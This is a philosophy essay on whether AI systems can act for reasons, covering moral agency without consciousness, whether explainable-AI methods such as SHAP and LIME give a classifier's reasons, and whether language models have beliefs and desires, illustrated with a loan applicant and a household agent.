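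Another proposal from the debate between McDowell and Dreyfus adds a "space of motivations" to the space of reasons and the realm of law. We can make sense of something a creature does by saying what motivated it, without citing a law or giving a reason for which it acted. Suppose the room gets colder and Ruth pulls her cardigan round her while reading. If her brother asks why, she may say she hadn't noticed doing it. By Anscombe's test, his question then doesn't apply. Yet the cold explains what Ruth did in a way that makes sense from her point of view, which is not how it explains a window misting up.

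This proposal would let Dreyfus accommodate skills and infants, while McDowell could reserve the space of reasons for people who can ask whether their reasons are good. But it needs a way to distinguish motivations from ordinary causes. A natural suggestion is that the cold motivates Ruth because of how it feels to her. If so, creatures need sentience to have motivations and sapience to have reasons, which would explain why both seem to matter. A system with reasons but no feelings would then have nothing like the motivations from which our own reasons seem to have developed.

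The two conditions allow four combinations:

| | Sapient | Not sapient |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentient** | Ruth | A baby; the parrot; the cat, unless Temple is right about concepts |
| **Not sentient** | Disputed: a company; the household agent; an imagined robot with no experiences | The rain sensor; a thermometer |

Someone who thinks that reasons require experience would say that only things in the top row could have them, while Brandom would limit them to the left-hand column. The two views agree about Ruth and about the rain sensor, so it would matter which is right only for something in the disputed cell. A company can have policies and give its reasons for them, but it isn't a clean test because its members are conscious.

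### Agency without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that something without conscious experience could act for reasons, including moral ones. She imagines a sophisticated robot with every ability we could give it except conscious experience, and asks whether it could be a moral agent, by which she means something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She argues that the robot could have each of four abilities that moral agency requires.

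On the standard theory, acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that some of these don't feel like anything, such as believing that Switzerland is a country or wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. She also points out that people drive without being aware of every press of the brake. Searle had already answered a similar example of Block's in 1990, saying that a driver on "automatic pilot" is only paying less attention and would crash if he were really unconscious of the road.

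**Moral concepts.** Raffaele Rodogno compared a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours by touch. He thought she could not fully grasp the connections between colours and moods. Semler replied that she can still have the concept of red and can learn that blue makes people calm. She is the opposite of Brandom's parrot, since she knows what follows from a thing's being red but has never seen red.

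Suppose Aleks can take a quick path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a slower path, on which he wouldn't. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice that someone would get hurt, count this against the quick path, and be able to change his route because of it. Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must also "feel the pull" of such reasons. Semler answers that people often decide what to do without feeling any pull, or against the pull they feel.

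For moral understanding, Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as explaining in your own words why something is wrong and working out whether a similar case is also wrong. None of these abilities is described in terms of experience.

In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) says that because some beliefs, desires and intentions are not conscious, we can imagine a being that has only unconscious ones. This is the weak point in her argument, because some of these states being unconscious doesn't show that all of them could be. Any particular banknote might be a forgery, but they couldn't all be, because there would be no real ones to copy. A defender of phenomenal intentionality could likewise accept everything Semler says about Kaitlyn, and add that Kaitlyn has unconscious beliefs only because she is sometimes conscious. Semler can reply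 that the leading theories of belief do not mention consciousness. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on her opponents, but they reject those theories.

Others argue that responsibility itself requires feeling. According to *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, it is irrational to praise or punish anything that isn't conscious, because praise and punishment are responses to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Semler agrees that praising a robot would be silly if the point of praise is to make the recipient happy, but she thinks a robot could still deserve praise for helping a stranger because doing so was right.

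The two sides may mean different things by holding someone responsible. The robot seems to qualify if this means asking for someone's reasons and expecting her to act on better ones, but not if it means wanting her to feel sorry. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) argues that an agent without consciousness would differ from a human one in its moral status and in what it could feel. She thinks these differences affect relationships and responsibility, and give us grounds for requiring people to make certain decisions themselves.

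The arguments so far concern what is possible, but Semler also argues in her thesis that existing AI systems, including large language models, do not act intentionally. She says they lack beliefs and desires, an objection that would apply even if consciousness did not matter.

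## Whether explainable AI gives a model's reasons, 2019 to 2025

Banks and employers already give people what look like a machine's reasons for rejecting them, whether or not Semler is right that today's systems have no beliefs or desires. Suppose Ruth asks her bank for a loan. The bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes such as "lend" and "refuse". It gives her application 39 points out of 100, and the bank refuses anyone with fewer than 50. When Ruth asks why, the bank cites her low income. Was her income the classifier's reason for the score, or only a cause of it?

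### How the bank gets its answer

The classifier is a neural network. It combines Ruth's details using a huge number of weights, which a training process adjusted until the scores fitted the bank's records of past borrowers. The bank's engineers can read the weights, but they can't tell from them which of Ruth's details mattered. So they run a second program, which takes her application and score and gives each detail, or feature, a number for its contribution to the score. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes explanations of this general form as the most common in the research literature.

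SHAP, one of the leading methods, uses a calculation from game theory. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) explains it with a shared taxi. If Alice books the car, it costs $10, and Bob's joining her adds another $10. If Bob books, it costs $15 because his customer rating is worse, and Alice's joining him adds $5. Alice's fair share is the average of the $10 and $5 she adds, which is $7.50. Bob's, calculated the same way, is $12.50.

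We can treat Ruth's income and debts in the same way. Suppose the classifier gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant's | Typical applicant's | 60 |
| Ruth's | Typical applicant's | 44 |
| Typical applicant's | Ruth's | 51 |
| Ruth's | Ruth's | 39 |

If we put in Ruth's income first, it takes 16 points off the score. If we put in her debts first, her income then takes off 12. The average is 14, so SHAP would report −14 for income. Her debts take off 9 if they go in first and 5 if they go in second, so SHAP would report −7 for debts. Adding both contributions to the starting score of 60 gives her final score: 60 − 14 − 7 = 39.

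LIME, another leading method, finds a simple formula that gives the same result for Ruth as the network does, and reports how heavily the formula weights each feature. Babic and colleagues compare this to drawing a straight line that touches a curve. The line fits well at one point but can't fit the whole curve, so Ruth's neighbour would get a different formula. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's remark that stand-ins like this have to be wrong somewhere. If one matched the network perfectly, the bank could use it instead of the network. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) compares such stand-ins to scientific models rather than to the explanations people give one another every day.

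"Because of her low income" is nevertheless a good causal explanation by the interventionist test. With a typical income, Ruth would have scored 51 and got the loan, whereas with typical debts she would have scored 44 and still been refused. A typical income would raise her score by 12. The figure of 14 averages that effect with the difference her income would have made to the score of somebody with different debts, so it is not the effect of any change she could make to her application.

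Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that we could explain such a score completely, as Hempel explained the melting butter. The network's weights would be the laws, and Ruth's details would be the particular conditions. Páez objects that laws have to be general, whereas one network's weights are particular facts. He also says that nobody can check which weights produced an output, which seems wrong if the bank has the file of weights. His stronger point is that someone who could see every weight still wouldn't know how to interpret them in terms of Ruth's income.

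### Whose reason is it?

Freitag, in *Reasons and 'because'*, distinguishes two uses of "because". We can use it to explain one fact by another, or to express our own reason for doing something. A loan officer who tells Ruth "I refused because your income is low" is expressing the officer's own reason. With the classifier, a separate program calculates how much each input contributed to the classifier's output, and the bank puts the results into a sentence, so the classifier itself doesn't express a reason.

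Low income may well be a normative reason for the bank to refuse, if people with low incomes often fail to repay. Babic and colleagues argue that explanation methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. The two can differ, as they did for the finance minister who taxed sugary drinks.

They think we should settle for normative reasons. An appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. Knowing how a decision was made also doesn't guarantee that it was a good one. They imagine a simple system for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. A patient who lost out because of his car could find out exactly why, but there would still be no good reason for the decision.

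This may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether the bank's lending is fair overall, but it won't be enough for Ruth if she suspects that the classifier marked her down for her postcode. Her low income could be an excellent reason to refuse her even if it made no difference to the classifier's output.

It may also be unclear what the reason is a reason *for*. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses a system that classes a woman called Lucie as high risk, and points out that we need to know exactly what the system's output means before we can ask for a reason for it. Ruth's 39 may mean that she is unlikely to repay, if the bank trained its classifier on records of who repaid, or only that past loan officers would have refused her, if the bank trained it on their decisions.

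### One standard for people and machines

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people apply a double standard when they demand more from a machine than the kind of reasons a person would give. Nobody can trace what happens in a loan officer's brain when she refuses an application, yet we accept her stated reasons. They concluded that we should accept similar explanations from a machine.

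Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, compares how much of different systems a person can grasp. She can take in a simple linear formula all at once, but can follow a long list of rules only step by step. She can do neither with a deep network, although every calculation in it is mathematically exact. Zerilli puts human beings in the same category as deep networks.

Zerilli thinks that to judge whether a decision was justified, we often need only an explanation that has roughly the form of a belief and a desire and tracks how the system behaves. If we say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, we can criticise that reasoning without knowing anything about her brain. Zerilli relies here on Dennett's intentional stance, which lets him say that the classifier refused Ruth because it "believed"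 that she was unlikely to repay and "wanted" to avoid bad loans. Ruth can dispute the belief, for example by pointing out that the application left out the rent from her lodger.

To meet the requirement that it track behaviour, an explanation has to fit more than one decision. If LIME's formula for Ruth doesn't hold for her neighbour, it tracks the classifier only in cases very like hers. We learn no more from a belief and a desire that fit a single refusal than from the ones Dennett invented for his lectern. If an explanation did track the classifier's behaviour across all its cases, Zerilli would have shown that we can use it to assess the bank's decisions. We could do that even if the classifier had no reasons.

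### Why a responsible person might need the system's reasons

Someone who has to answer for a decision may need more than someone who assesses it from outside. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022), Herbert, a human resources manager, has to choose among applicants for a management job. If he rejects one of them, April, because she is a Black woman, we can blame him. But if a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reason, and nobody could have foreseen it, there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

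Baum and colleagues argue as follows:

1. To close the gap, a person often has to make the final decision, using the system's recommendation.
2. A person is responsible for a decision only if she knows enough about what she is doing.
3. Herbert doesn't know enough if he has a ranking and no explanation of it.
4. An explanation that gives reasons suits him best, especially when he disagrees with the system.

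The second step resembles Davidson's point about the prowler. Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her, if he did not know he was doing so.

When Herbert disagrees with the system's ranking, he needs to know what it was based on. He and the system may each have information the other lacks, so the recommendation may be the best one given the system's information but a terrible one given all the information they have between them. Herbert can't combine that information unless he knows the basis for the ranking. If he learns that April came last because she had supposedly never managed a team, he can point out that she ran one for six years at a company that has since closed.

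That is a strong case for telling Herbert which considerations affected the ranking, but it does not show that the system took them to be reasons. If Ruth learns that burnt toast set off a smoke alarm, she knows enough to ignore it, even if the alarm had no reason to ring. Herbert similarly needs to know what made the difference, in terms he can weigh against what he knows. Baum and colleagues treat it as a further question whether, and how, reason explanations can be made to fit AI systems.

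### Reasons that regulate what people do next

Uwe Peters, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replied to the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. When people give reasons for a decision, they often then regulate their thoughts and actions to match what they said. Suppose a loan officer tells Ruth that her income was too low. The officer then has a motive to refuse the next applicant with that income, even one she likes, and to reconsider if Ruth gets a better-paid job. The reason she gave may poorly reflect what moved her at the time, but having given it makes it a better guide to what she will do.

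A SHAP explanation has no such effect on the classifier, whose weights stay the same whatever the bank tells Ruth. The classifier may be more consistent than the loan officer, since it will probably give the same application the same score next week, but if the explanation was misleading, the classifier will consistently fail to match it. The bank could retrain the classifier to match the explanation, but then the bank would be the one keeping its word.

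Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent for this reason. He also warns that people may expect a machine to live up to its explanations because they are used to people who do. But in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he argues that explainable AI can give the public reasons that justify an opaque system's conclusions, so he doesn't think the methods are useless.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor says that people often want explanations that are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes, she says that asking for someone's reasons means treating her as a rational being like oneself. A machine lacks the usual grounds for this, such as sentience or rationality, so asking it for reasons is like asking a cloud to explain why it rained. Downes answers that human beings don't work that way either.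 But even if the loan officer can't see how her own brain works, Ruth can challenge her and get her to change her mind.

### Graff's argument against machine reasons

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Joris Graff (2025) names Zerilli and Baum et al. as defenders of the idea that explanation methods reveal a model's reasons. He divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither can be applied to these methods.

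According to causal and dispositional theories, Ruth's reason for shutting the skylight depends on states of hers that caused or disposed her to shut it. Those states must involve her taking something, such as the rain, to count in favour of shutting it. Graff says it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could be the basis of an attitude like that.

It is not very clear how the states of Ruth's brain could be either, but causalists credit her with reasons without first settling this. So Graff needs a relevant difference between Ruth and the classifier, and Ruth's other dispositions seem to provide one. If she takes the rain to favour shutting the skylight, she will also tend to reopen it when she learns about the sprinkler, and to put up with a wet floor if the room is full of smoke.

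The classifier has a little of this. A low income lowers the score and large savings may raise it again, which looks something like weighing reasons. But if Ruth's brother offers to guarantee the loan, her income hardly matters, yet his offer can't affect the score unless the form has a box for guarantors. If weighing were enough for having reasons, a rain sensor wired to a smoke detector, so that smoke keeps the skylight open in the rain, would have reasons too.

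Dretske's theory is a bigger problem for Graff, because it explains how training could give a state its meaning. A low income now lowers the score because low incomes were correlated with missed payments in the bank's records. For a similar reason, Ruth's cat learned to run when it heard drops on the shed roof. Dretske might therefore have to grant that the classifier has something like a belief about who repays. But the cat runs only when it also wants to stay dry, and the classifier has no state that functions like that desire.

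Interpretative theories, the other family, hold that a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative "why" questions about the decision-maker accurately, and must assume that it has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. He argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

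Anscombe's repeated "Why?" illustrates his point. If we ask the loan officer why she refused, she says Ruth's income is low. If we ask why that matters, she says Ruth might not be able to repay, and if we ask why she cares, she may say the bank would lose money or Ruth could lose her house. SHAP can answer at most the first question. We can add that the bank wants its money back, but that is the bank's concern rather than the model's.

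This seems right about the classifier, but less so about a chess computer. It moved its knight to protect its queen, and it protected its queen to avoid losing. Winning at chess is a concern anyone can recognise, and Dennett's method of interpretation doesn't require a deeper one. Requiring concerns to be recognisable is also a problem, because if Block's Martians cared about things we couldn't understand, we couldn't explain their actions by their reasons, but they might still have reasons.

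In his 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff goes further and argues that no current or foreseeable AI system has moral reasons, because none shares our "form of life", Wittgenstein's term. His argument could rule out moral reasons even for a system with plain goals. It is close to McDowell's idea that we learn to respond to reasons by growing up among other people.

### The case for machine reasons

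Eva Schmidt, Kevin Baum and two colleagues defend the opposite view in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, arguing that it can be fitting to explain what an AI system does by its practical reasons and its reasoning. Schmidt has presented the work as a talk, but it does not appear to have been published. The argument starts from the idea that people use these systems because the systems do their jobs so well.

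One argument that a system responds to reasons starts from its success. If it keeps recommending what there is good reason to do, including in cases its makers never thought of, this would be a strange coincidence unless it was somehow responding to those reasons. The argument needs a kind of success that only reasoning could explain, because thermometers also work well and nobody explains their readings by their reasoning. Block's machine would also work well for an hour. A classifier that produces one score from a fixed list of features is a poor candidate for the kind of success the argument needs.

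*Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), an interview, contains a possible objection. A fragile glass breaks whenever something strikes it, whereas people have two-way powers, meaning they can do a thing or refrain from it. Current AI systems plausibly lack such powers, and the classifier certainly looks more like the glass. Many causalists would reply that acting for a reason requires only the right sort of cause, whether or not the agent could have refrained.

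### How people explain self-driving cars

People who are not philosophers explain machines by purposes quite readily. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people watch short traffic scenes, covering 14 scenarios, and explain in their own words what a blue car did. The researchers asked for different kinds of explanation:

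- **Mechanistic:** how did the situation influence the car to act as it did?
- **Teleological:** why did the car do this, and not something else, to reach its goal?
- **Counterfactual:** what would have to change for the car to act differently?

Another 382 people then rated the explanations on qualities such as overall quality and trustworthiness. They rated the teleological ones significantly higher than the counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to them to be about purposes, the better they tended to rate it, and this predicted their ratings better than anything else the researchers considered. People referred to mental states as often when explaining an autonomous vehicle as when explaining a human driver.

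Earlier studies had found that people liked counterfactual explanations. In one, a program judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and people preferred explanations like "if the person had drunk 3 units" to being told what had caused the result. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that this preference may not hold for a system complex enough for people to think of it as an agent. If a car stops for pedestrians, "it would not have stopped if they had not been crossing" gives the cause but leaves out the purpose of stopping.

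None of this shows that the car has purposes. The participants saw what it did on the road but knew nothing about what went on inside it. If a human driver and a computer stop in the same way for the same pedestrians, it is not surprising that people describe them in the same words. Adults sometimes accept explanations that give purposes even to inanimate processes, particularly when they are in a hurry. Dennett could say that talk of purposes is justified if it helps us predict the car, but these ratings measured how good an explanation seemed, not whether it helped anyone predict what the car would do next.

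The car may well have a program that compares routes and chooses the one that best serves a goal. We would learn that from its engineers, and we would still have to ask whether the goal was the car's or theirs. How much participants thought an explanation was about purposes also best predicted how trustworthy they found it. This gives some support to Graff's worry that people will rely too much on a machine whose explanations sound like reasons.

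## Whether language models act for reasons, 2022 to 2026

The bank needed a second program to find out which of Ruth's details had lowered her score, but a language model will write a reason for its output when asked. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine found such answers so convincing that he declared one of the company's models conscious and looked for a lawyer to represent it. Hardly any experts agreed with him. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether language models act for reasons, which is a separate question from whether they are conscious if having reasons doesn't require feeling anything. Some think we can already answer it from how the models work.

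### Learned probabilities

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that reasons do not guide what a language model writes, because its outputs come from probabilities that it learned from data. Suppose that the agent that runs Ruth's house has read the weather forecast, and its model now has to continue the sentence "The skylight should be". The model computes a probability for every word that could come next, and the software then draws one at random in accordance with those probabilities. Engineers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. Halving it from its usual value squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent, which makes likely words likelier still. (The numbers here are invented.)

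| Next word | Dry forecast | Rain forecast | Rain forecast, half the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 10% | 90% | 99.3% |
| left | 60% | 7% | 0.6% |
| opened | 30% | 3% | 0.1% |

Because of the draw, the same prompt can produce different outputs. Keshet argues that this shouldn't be mistaken for a choice between alternatives, since randomness makes an output harder to predict but doesn't give it an author. That is surely right. If Ruth tossed a coin to decide about the skylight, the coin's landing heads would not be something she did for a reason.

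But the forecast had its effect before the random draw, when it raised the probability of "closed" from 10 per cent to 90. If the agent has reasons, that earlier step is the place to look for them. The question of whether it has them would be the same if engineers removed the randomness and always took the most likely word.

Keshet thinks the probabilities reflect only which words tend to go together in human writing. He extends this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may produce several candidate explanations and select the one that comes up most often, but in his view it does not understand them as competing reasons.

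Keshet writes that training never involves sampling, only predicting the next word of existing text, but this leaves out part of how companies train chatbots. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a second phase in which people or other AI systems rate a model's responses, and engineers adjust the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. So a chatbot's next-word probabilities depend on what raters approved of as well as on what people tend to write. That doesn't show that the chatbot has reasons, since the second phase is as mechanical as the first.

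The argument from mechanism also needs a principle that connects mechanisms with reasons. In full it would go something like this:

1. A complete account of how the model produces its outputs mentions only learned probabilities and the arithmetic behind them.
2. If a complete account of how something produces its outputs does not mention reasons, then reasons do not guide it.
3. So reasons do not guide the model.

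Now put Ruth in place of the model. A complete account of how her arm moved would mention nerve cells and muscles but no reasons, so by the second step reasons never guide her either. The argument would prove that nobody acts for reasons. (Kim's exclusion argument threatens a similar result, but he used it to argue that beliefs are brain states.)

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes this objection using three levels of description that the cognitive scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. Take the way people detect temperature:

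- **Computational level:** what the system is for, which is to monitor whether it is too hot or too cold.
- **Algorithmic level:** how it does this, by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors.
- **Implementational level:** what carries out the comparison, which is a pathway from the skin through the spinal cord to the brain.

Nobody thinks that the third description makes the first one false. Likewise, describing a language model as multiplying matrices does not rule out describing it as believing that rain is coming. But Marr's levels don't show that the model has this belief. They don't include beliefs and desires, which Shevlin would add as a further level for whole systems.

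Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call the inference from "it predicts words" to "it just predicts words" a fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. A more careful sceptic might say that word prediction explains everything the model does, leaving nothing for understanding to explain. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, she has assumed her conclusion.

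The sceptic can avoid begging the question by saying that she means everything the model does, described neutrally, such as which words appear on the screen. But her argument then applies equally to Ruth, whose movements a physiologist could describe just as neutrally.

Keshet's argument need not imply that people lack reasons, because it doesn't rely on mechanism alone. He accepts that a physical system could have original intentionality, and that free will does not require indeterminism. He concludes that language models are not morally responsible, since they lack original intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own. But when he argues that they lack these things, he often appeals to mechanism, saying that statistical correlations rather than reasons govern their behaviour. That contrast needs support, because a system could respond to reasons through correlations it has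 learned, as Ruth's cat perhaps does.

Mechanism may matter more to some mental concepts than to others. About 4 per cent of people report having no mental imagery, yet many of them can tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, a task that other people do by imagining the object turning. We say that they do it without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind, because having imagery means doing the task in a certain way. Shevlin calls concepts like this deep, and thinks that belief and desire are relatively shallow, meaning that they depend more on what a system does than on how it does it. Acting for a reason seems to lie somewhere in between. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a list, suggests that some ways of producing sensible behaviour don't count as acting for a reason.

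Shevlin also accepts one argument against trusting what a model says about itself. People often write about what they think and feel, so a model that learned from their writing would do so too, whether or not it thought or felt anything. The agent's log is therefore weak evidence of what led it to act, and we have good reason to look for tests that do not depend on it.

### Representations inside the model

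Goldstein and Levinstein propose two such tests. A system with beliefs and desires must have internal states that represent the world, and it must have stable dispositions to act. They think language models pass the first test, and that nobody yet knows whether the models pass the second.

Their main example for the first is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board, but it learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then did the following:

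1. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.
2. They considered whether the probe might be working out the board for itself from traces of the move list, so that the model made no use of the information.
3. To find out, they altered the model's internal activity so that it matched a different board. The moves that the model predicted changed accordingly.

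The third step is an interventionist test of the kind Woodward describes. The model also handled games that began with an opening left out of its training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

Researchers have since traced longer processes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. When it writes a rhyming poem, features for possible rhyme words become active before it starts the line that will end with one of them. A concept also activates many of the same features whether it is expressed in English, French or Chinese.

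Other results are less favourable. Some models that learned a fact in the form "A is B" could not use it in the form "B is A". Othello-GPT may choose its moves with thousands of one-off rules instead of a few general ones. Much of the evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein published in 2026 comes from Othello-GPT, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are older than today's leading models. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments on newer models to learn whether the successes and failures still hold.

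Suppose engineers find a state in Ruth's agent that occurs whenever rain is forecast, and the skylight stays open when they suppress that state. Friedman and Duede have argued that any interpretation of what a probe finds inside a model must fit how the model behaves. On their view, these findings alone would not show that the state is the agent's belief that rain is coming. If the same state also led the agent to turn on the garden sprinkler and tell Ruth to leave her umbrella at home, the state would be hard to call a belief about rain, however well it matched the forecast. Davidson could have made the same point about the imaginary device that reads beliefs from brains.

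Another worry is that training selects a model's states for predicting words, not for tracking the weather. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a good means of predicting words. For example, a model that represents some physics will do better at continuing a physics textbook. On Dretske's account of belief, this would bring the agent's rain state closer to the cat's.

### Dispositions to act

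The second test is harder to pass. Someone who wants a dry floor will shut a skylight, but she will also put a bucket under a leak, move the rug or phone a roofer. Goldstein and Levinstein look for this flexibility in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Researchers found that GPT-3 tended to make higher offers after it had played the receiver. GPT-4 did not, but it asked for less as the receiver after it had played the proposer. This suggests that the models could adjust to other players, although the earlier text may simply have influenced the later text.

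Agents that write software provide better evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a fault in one file and wants the program to work. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications:

- A user sets the agent's goals.
- Many agents begin each session without any memory of the last, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs.
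- Training, the company's instructions and the user's request all shape what an agent does, and may pull in different directions.

The first is not a serious obstacle. A roofer who mends Ruth's skylight because she asked him to has a goal that came from someone else, but he still has his own reasons for choosing one sealant over another. The second matters more to whether the agent has a settled character than to whether it had a reason at a particular time. The third is a form of instability, and it is the hardest to answer.

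The second test, applied to the skylight, is what the agent would do if circumstances changed. If the motor jammed, a timer would send the command again or do nothing. If the agent instead messages Ruth, asks a neighbour to look in and postpones the delivery of a new rug, then wanting the floor dry begins to explain several of its actions together. If it only ever sends one command when it reads the word "rain", it has not passed any test that the sensor on the roof would fail.

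### Acting for reasons as one part of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes five dimensions on which systems can differ, and acting for reasons is only one of them. He thinks it is a mistake to ask simply whether a system is an agent.

| Dimension | What it takes | The household agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or keeping up certain states in varied conditions | Yes, if it keeps the house dry by different means |
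| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning | Some, if it checks the forecast unasked |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a human in between | Yes, through the motor |
| Planning | Taking steps now for the sake of later results | Some, since it acts before the rain |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Disputed |

Dung denied autonomy and efficacy to language models that only answer prompts with text. That judgement fits the chatbots of 2023 but not an agent with control of a motor. Neither autonomy nor efficacy settles whether a system has reasons. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has little efficacy on Dung's account but may have reasons for everything she says. A robot that moved at random could be quite independent of its makers without having reasons for anything.

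Dung proposes two conditions that are together sufficient for acting for reasons. The system must have beliefs, and it must be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons and then endorse or revise them. He takes his account of belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, who require states that carry information, have some structure, can combine with one another and with different motivations, and change with new evidence. Dung does not include consciousness in either condition, but he says that whether acting for reasons requires it remains an open question.

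Patrick Butlin's rival proposal is less demanding. He argues that some systems act for reasons if they represent what their actions would lead to and how valuable each result would be, and choose on that basis. Dung classes this as a high degree of goal-directedness, and worries that a looser standard would include brain calculations that help control our movements, which we can neither reflect on nor experience. For example, Ruth's brain may compute how far to reach for the cord, but she doesn't have a reason for each number in the calculation.

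Whether the agent could meet Dung's conditions depends partly on whether it can change its beliefs. The weights of its model normally stay fixed after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models adapt to what they read during a conversation. When Ruth's brother explains that the forecast was for another town, the agent may reopen the skylight and stop expecting rain for the rest of that session. Unless it saves the correction, the change won't carry over to the next session.

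Reflection is harder to judge. The agent can write "the forecast was for the wrong town, so I had no good reason to shut the skylight". This sentence serves at least part of the function of reflection if it changes what the agent does next; otherwise it is only a comment. Experiments on whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers bear directly on this question. The baby who reaches for her bottle cannot reflect in this way, but Dung leaves open whether reflection is necessary, so his account does not exclude her.

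### When nothing else explains it as well

Christian List, who used the example of a drug dose in his reply to Kim, proposes in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) that a system has free will if it can act on beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and has control over what it does. It has control if its beliefs and goals, and not some finer detail of its workings, make the difference to its actions. He thinks we should accept that a system meets these conditions only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour better than not doing so.

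A chess computer fails this test. We can explain its moves by saying that it chooses the best one, or by giving a rule that takes it from each board position to the next. List thinks the second explanation is just as good and perhaps simpler, so we shouldn't say that the machine makes choices. He and Dennett therefore draw different conclusions about the same machine. List admits in a note that the second explanation may not be fully independent of the first, since we might be able to state the rule only by saying that the computer picks the move with the highest value.

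The household agent's actions could be explained by a rule or by reasons. If it is instructed to "close the skylight whenever rain is forecast", the rule explains the closing as well as any belief does. But suppose that rain is forecast, the kitchen is full of smoke, and Ruth has said that her brother is asleep under the skylight. The agent opens a side window, closes the skylight halfway and sets an alarm to check again in ten minutes. Nobody wrote a rule for this. An account of what the agent was trying to do, and what it took the situation to be, would be far more informative than a list of its computations, and would help us predict what it would do if the smoke cleared.

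List says we could attribute free will to an AI system, as we do to people, if it is too complex to explain in practice without referring to beliefs and goals. Complexity alone cannot be enough. Nobody can predict a storm by following every molecule, but we don't conclude that the storm had a reason to turn north. Explanations by beliefs and goals must also succeed where the others fail. If success is measured by what human beings can manage, Nozick's clever Martians are a problem again, because they could explain the agent as easily as a thermostat. List can answer this because he treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the system is an agent, not as what makes it one. The strength of the evidence can then depend on the observer, even though whether the system is an agent does not.

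### Starting from the whole pattern of behaviour

Cappelen and Dever start from observable behavior, such as ChatGPT answering a question about the capital of France, rather than from a theory of belief. They hold that something that answers questions and makes suggestions has the beliefs and desires that go with doing so. On this view, if the agent answers Ruth's brother when he asks why the skylight is shut, it has understood him, believes something about the skylight, and wants to tell him.

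We treat people this way, and it would be odd to expect someone to have a theory of representation before she believes that her neighbour has answered a question. But we already know that people's answers involve understanding. Block's machine would give the same replies without understanding anything, so the observation is good evidence only if we have some reason to think the agent is unlike that machine. The findings on Othello-GPT and rhyming poems help provide such a reason, because they show that at least some language models do more than look things up.

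The British philosopher Keith Frankish has given a narrower account, on which a chatbot plays a game of conversation and aims only to make suitable moves in it. This would let us credit it with reasons without supposing that it cares about the capital of France. The agent's reason for writing "rain is forecast" in the log would be that it was a suitable thing to write. But the command to the motor, unlike the log entry, keeps water off the floor, and to explain it in the same way we would have to count commands as moves too. It would then be hard to say how an agent that consistently made good moves in running a house differed from one that wanted to run it well.

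### Changing answers and changing parts

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour. Suppose the agent shuts the skylight when the weather service writes "rain by four" but leaves it open when the service writes "wet from four". Either it has two conflicting beliefs about what rain does to floors, or it has no settled belief about it.

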